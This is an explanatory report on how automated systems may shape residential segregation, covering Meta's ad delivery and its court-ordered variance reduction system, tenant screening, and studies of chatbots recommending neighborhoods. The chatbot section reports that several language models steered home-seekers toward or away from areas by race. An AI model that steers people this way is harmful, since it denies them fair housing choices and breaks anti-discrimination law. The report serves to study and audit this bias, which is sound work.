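The most common measure of residential segregation is the dissimilarity index. It is 0 if every neighborhood has the same mix of two groups and 1 if no neighborhood contains both. The formula is

D = ½ × the sum, over all neighborhoods, of |a / A − b / B|

where a and b are the numbers of households from each group in a neighborhood, and A and B are the totals for the city. Suppose a city has 1,000 households from each group:

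| Neighborhood | Group A | Group B | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 0.3 |
| East | 300 | 200 | 0.1 |
| West | 200 | 300 | 0.1 |
| South | 100 | 400 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 0.8, so the index is 0.4. This means 40 percent of either group would have to move for every neighborhood to have the same mix.

Suppose ten group B households who would have lived in North end up in South, because they never saw an ad for a home in North or a landlord there refused them. The index rises to 0.41. If the same thing happened every year for ten years and nothing offset it, the index would reach 0.5. Steering 1 percent of a group each year could therefore have a large effect over time, but it would be hard to detect in any single year.

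### How an ad for everyone reaches only some people

When someone opens Facebook, the company runs an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Facebook ranks each ad by

total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click and sets no limits on who sees the ad. Facebook's model predicts a 3 percent chance that one user will click and a 2 percent chance that another will. Without the quality score, the ad is worth 6 cents when shown to the first user and 4 cents when shown to the second. If a rival's ad is worth 5 cents for both, only the first user sees the landlord's ad. If the model generally predicts fewer clicks from one racial group, the ad will mostly go to other people, even though the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

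For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether an ad's content affects who sees it. They ran competing ads with the same budget and target audience, so that only the content differed. Over 75 percent of the people shown a bodybuilding ad were men, and over 90 percent of those shown a cosmetics ad were women.

These differences appeared as soon as the ads began to run, which suggests that they didn't simply reflect who clicked on the ads. To find the cause, the researchers made the pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, ads with invisible "masculine" pictures still reached audiences that were about 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for invisible "feminine" ones. No viewer could have reacted to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have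 classified them and predicted who would be interested.

An advertiser's budget also affected who saw the ad. The same ad's audience was over 55 percent men on a very low daily budget and under 45 percent men on a high one. This fits the theory that advertisers compete harder for women's attention, so an advertiser with little money loses more of the auctions to show ads to women.

Race was harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook reports where viewers live, so a viewer's region revealed their likely race. They ran each housing ad twice, with the two groups' regions swapped the second time, so that local tastes in housing couldn't explain the result.

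Ads for cheap homes for sale reached an audience that was about 51 percent Black, while ads for luxury rentals reached one that was about 73 percent Black. A generic ad that linked to Google reached an audience similar to the one for luxury rentals. Compared with this baseline, Facebook showed the ads for cheap homes to a disproportionately white audience. The audiences for job ads varied even more. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male, while ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 percent Black.

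Ali and colleagues tested only their own ads and don't claim that all housing ads are similarly skewed. But their experiments show that an advertiser can target everyone and still reach a racially skewed audience. They also weaken Facebook's argument in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". CoreLogic avoided liability for its screening software because the landlord had chosen the settings. Facebook would find it harder to use that defense, because its own model selects who sees an ad within the audience the advertiser chose.

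### The case against Facebook

In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news outlet, showed that it could buy housing ads on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later settled several lawsuits and stopped letting housing, job and credit advertisers target people by age, gender or ZIP code. Those limits apply to the audience an advertiser selects, but Facebook's model still determines which people in that audience see the ad, so some groups can still see it more than others. The limits may even increase the model's influence, because the audiences are now broader.

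HUD investigated and charged Facebook with discrimination, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, as the company was by then called. It was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department, Meta had broken the law in three ways:

- It let and encouraged advertisers to use race, sex and other protected characteristics to decide who could see housing ads.
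- It offered a tool, latterly called Special Ad Audience, that found users who resembled an advertiser's chosen group and could take race, religion and sex into account.
- Its delivery system relied partly on protected characteristics to choose who in the target audience would see an ad.

The lawsuit alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The disparate treatment claim would matter more if the government brought the case today, because federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact. If Meta's models did use protected characteristics as inputs, disparate treatment would also be easier to prove than in most cases about scores.

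Meta settled at once, agreeing to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and to stop offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads. Its larger obligation was to build a system that would bring the audience that saw an ad closer to the one the advertiser had chosen. If the government had found the new system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the lawsuit would have gone ahead.

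### How the variance reduction system works

Meta called its solution the Variance Reduction System. For each housing ad, the system compares the people who could have seen the ad with those who did. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the calculation. It resembles the dissimilarity index, but compares two audiences instead of two groups' neighborhoods. Suppose an ad has these figures:

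| | Share of the eligible audience | Share of actual views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| White | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Half the sum of the differences is 15 percent, which Meta calls the variance. This means 15 percent of the ad's views would have to go to people in different groups to match the eligible audience. While the ad runs, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to reduce the variance. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, much as lenders do, so it may also miss differences between Black and white people who live in the same area.

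In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for housing ads with at least 1,000 views. By the end of that year, the variance had to be 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of these ads when measured by sex and 81 percent when measured by race.

People who object to racial balancing could object to this system because it uses estimates of race to change who sees an ad. Meta could answer that the system only tries to match the racial mix of the advertiser's target audience, correcting a skew that Meta introduced. This also limits the system, because if an advertiser chooses a mostly white audience, the ad will still be shown mostly to white people.

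### What later audits found

The settlement required an outside reviewer, and Meta proposed and paid for a consulting firm, Guidehouse, with the government's consent. The Justice Department's online case history lists five Guidehouse reports up to late 2024. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no ads and sees no data on costs, so it can catch errors in Meta's arithmetic more easily than errors in the underlying figures.

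Imana and colleagues ran a more independent test by buying ads in pairs. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and left the other unlabeled. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they advertised other things, including a hair product, golf, colleges and insurance. They used 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

The variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs without the system. When the system was on, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. This may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. But ads for such different products probably wouldn't have reached such similar audiences if the system had no effect. The system changed the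 variance by sex less, because that variance was already below 5 percent in most pairs without it.

With the system on, ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 percent. For the hair product, the system narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people. In four of the six pairs, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared.

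A civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against Facebook told ProPublica in 2022 that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will", not feasibility. Results from the paired ads mostly support that view, since Meta reduced the skew once it had to. They also show that Meta passed the cost on to advertisers. This may have been unnecessary, because Imana and colleagues found that splitting an ad's budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's system.

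The targets themselves have some weaknesses:

- They count views instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a perfectly balanced audience.
- They count every ad equally, whatever its size. Up to 19 percent of ads may miss the 10 percent target for race. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of all views, so Meta could in theory meet the target while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues had no evidence that it did so.

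Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44 percent of its audience was Black. With a credit or job label, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent with no label. The test covered only one product, but it suggests that Meta did much less where it had no legal target to meet.

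The settlement put Meta under court oversight through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. Unless the court extended the agreement, Meta is free to weaken the system or switch it off, but the Fair Housing Act still applies to its housing ads.

### Chatbots that recommend neighborhoods

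Steering means directing home-seekers toward or away from areas because of their race. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids it, but it has persisted, even though blatant refusals have become much rarer since then. Investigators usually test for steering by sending pairs of people who differ only in race to the same real estate agent. Researchers have now adapted this test to language models, which home-seekers increasingly ask for advice. Zillow, a large listings website, already has an app inside ChatGPT.

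In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) sent 168,000 requests to GPT-4 about renting or buying homes in ten large American cities where most residents belong to racial or ethnic minorities. The model's recommendations varied with the person's race, and it tended to steer minority home-seekers to neighborhoods with fewer opportunities.

*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, the civil rights group that is suing over the CFPB's new credit rule. They told each model to act as a real estate agent and suggest five ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York for a buyer who was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. Then they checked whether a model recommended ZIP codes more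 often when more of the residents shared the buyer's race.

Seven models, four cities and three groups gave 84 possible patterns. When the request gave only the buyer's race, 18 of them were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about four. In 17 of the 18, the model steered buyers toward areas with more residents of their own group. In the other, Llama 3.1 steered Hispanic buyers in Houston away from Hispanic areas. The strongest pattern was in Los Angeles, where Mistral Large's recommendations to Black buyers had a correlation of 0.90 with the Black share of residents.

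The models became less predictable when buyers also described what they wanted. The number of significant patterns rose to 25, but in eight of them the models now steered buyers away from their own group. Asking a model to first work out the buyer's priorities weakened the steering of Black buyers in many cases, but had mixed effects for white and Hispanic buyers.

Some of these correlations are not evidence of steering. A model that recommended mostly white areas to everyone would show a strong pattern for white buyers without treating them differently. Comparing recommendations for the same request from buyers of different races gives stronger evidence. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed Black families who wanted good schools and a safe, quiet area mostly to Black ZIP codes on the South Side, many of them with few opportunities. White and Hispanic families who asked for the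 same things, and families who didn't mention race, mostly got recommendations on the more prosperous North Side. Requests that focused on budget and commuting time produced little steering outside Houston.

All seven models are now old, and few people looking for a home begin by stating their race. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested three newer models (two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5). Lo invented 150 renters in New York and gave the models 120 real listings for each one, along with the renter's budget, commute and need for space. Some requests included a name that suggested the renter's identity, and others mentioned a housing voucher.

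Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. In the other, Claude Opus 5 recommended slightly cheaper apartments to voucher holders, which would help them. A further 105 comparisons of the recommended neighborhoods also showed no significant difference. The advice was equally poor for everyone. When the request was simple, 39 percent of the apartments that one GPT model recommended were worse than another on the same list that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms.

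Lo's experiment could probably have detected a rent difference of about $350 a month, but not one of $50. More importantly, the models could choose only from a fixed list of apartments, whereas Samad and colleagues let models name any ZIP code. A model may rank the apartments on a list fairly and still suggest different parts of a city to different people. Lo didn't test open-ended requests for advice, so it remains unclear whether current models steer people who make them.

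### When unequal access becomes segregation

Unequal access increases segregation only if it varies from place to place. The landlord with the cut-off of 600 approved 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. The next two cases involve a city with two neighborhoods, North and South, where 100 households from each group want to live.

| | Group A in North | Group A in South | Group B in North | Group B in South | Dissimilarity index |
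|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only landlords in North use the cut-off | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.3 |
| All landlords use the cut-off | 40 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In the first case, everyone applies in North, and applicants who are turned down rent in South instead. The cut-off creates segregation that would not otherwise exist. In the second case, half of each group applies in each neighborhood, and the segregation index stays at zero. But 50 households from group B have nowhere to live, compared with 20 from group A. The index covers only people who have found a home, so it can miss the worst effects of a score.

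If a platform shows Black users fewer ads for homes in every part of a city, they have less choice, but the city may not become more segregated. If it shows them fewer ads for homes in white areas, the city probably will become more segregated, unless they find those homes another way, such as through a listings website. Ali and colleagues measured who saw an ad, but not who rented or bought a home because of it.

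In Creating Moves to Opportunity, an experiment by economists and the housing authorities of Seattle and King County, Washington, the researchers gave randomly chosen families with vouchers help with their search, money for costs such as deposits, and support from staff who dealt directly with landlords. Of these families, 53 percent moved to areas where children from low-income families had tended to do well as adults, compared with 15 percent of families who received only the usual services. For families with vouchers, this is strong evidence against the view that people of different races live apart mainly because they want to. If that view were right, ads and scores would make little difference to where people live.

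The 38-percentage-point difference means that many families would have moved to such an area if they could have found a home there. If most had preferred poorer areas, the extra help would have changed little. The staff may have changed some families' minds, but a family persuaded by a few conversations probably had no strong attachment to the poorer area.

Such help might overcome a low tenant score, for example if someone explains a family's credit history to a landlord. But the families received all the help as a package, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem was screening and how much was money or lack of information. The experiment also measured moves to areas with better prospects for children, and such moves don't necessarily reduce racial segregation.

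Automated systems can also affect where people live by changing rents. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) examined five large landlords that the Justice Department had linked to rent-setting software. Between 2019 and 2023, rents rose faster in areas where these landlords owned more of the apartments, especially where most residents belonged to minorities. Higher rents could push people out, but Ranade didn't track whether anyone moved. The overall link between ownership and rent growth was also weak enough to be due to chance, and the study didn't measure the software's own effect on rents.

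### Feedback, and the missing evidence

Recommendations might have a larger effect over time if a system learns from choices it has already influenced, as a credit model does when it learns only from approved loans. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a loop for places to eat in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*. They used the real daily movements of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of the Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco metropolitan areas, and had an algorithm suggest where each person should eat. The algorithm learned from the results every week for about three simulated years.

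The more accurately an algorithm predicted people's past choices, the more it separated them by income. With the most accurate algorithm, people's experience of these places was 15 to 21 percent more segregated than in reality. Weng and colleagues then adjusted the rankings to favor less popular places, which reduced segregation under three of the four algorithms but made them modestly less accurate.

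This simulation models restaurant choice and income rather than housing and race. People choose a restaurant several times a week but move home only every few years, and restaurants don't check customers' credit. The result makes it plausible that a housing website learning from its users' clicks could gradually separate them, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

There appears to be no direct evidence that automated approval changes residential segregation. None of these experiments tracked where people ended up living after they were scored or shown an ad. A good study might compare cities or landlords that adopted a tenant score in different years. It would need the later addresses of both accepted and refused applicants to see whether those refused moved to more segregated areas.

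The history of redlining shows that decisions about access to credit can affect where people live, but that the effect can take a long time to measure. Aaronson and colleagues needed a century of census records to estimate the effect of the 1930s maps. Many landlords adopted automated screening only in the past few decades, and Facebook's ad system is newer still. Even a substantial effect might not yet be distinguishable from the effects of rising rents, new construction, immigration and other changes in a city.
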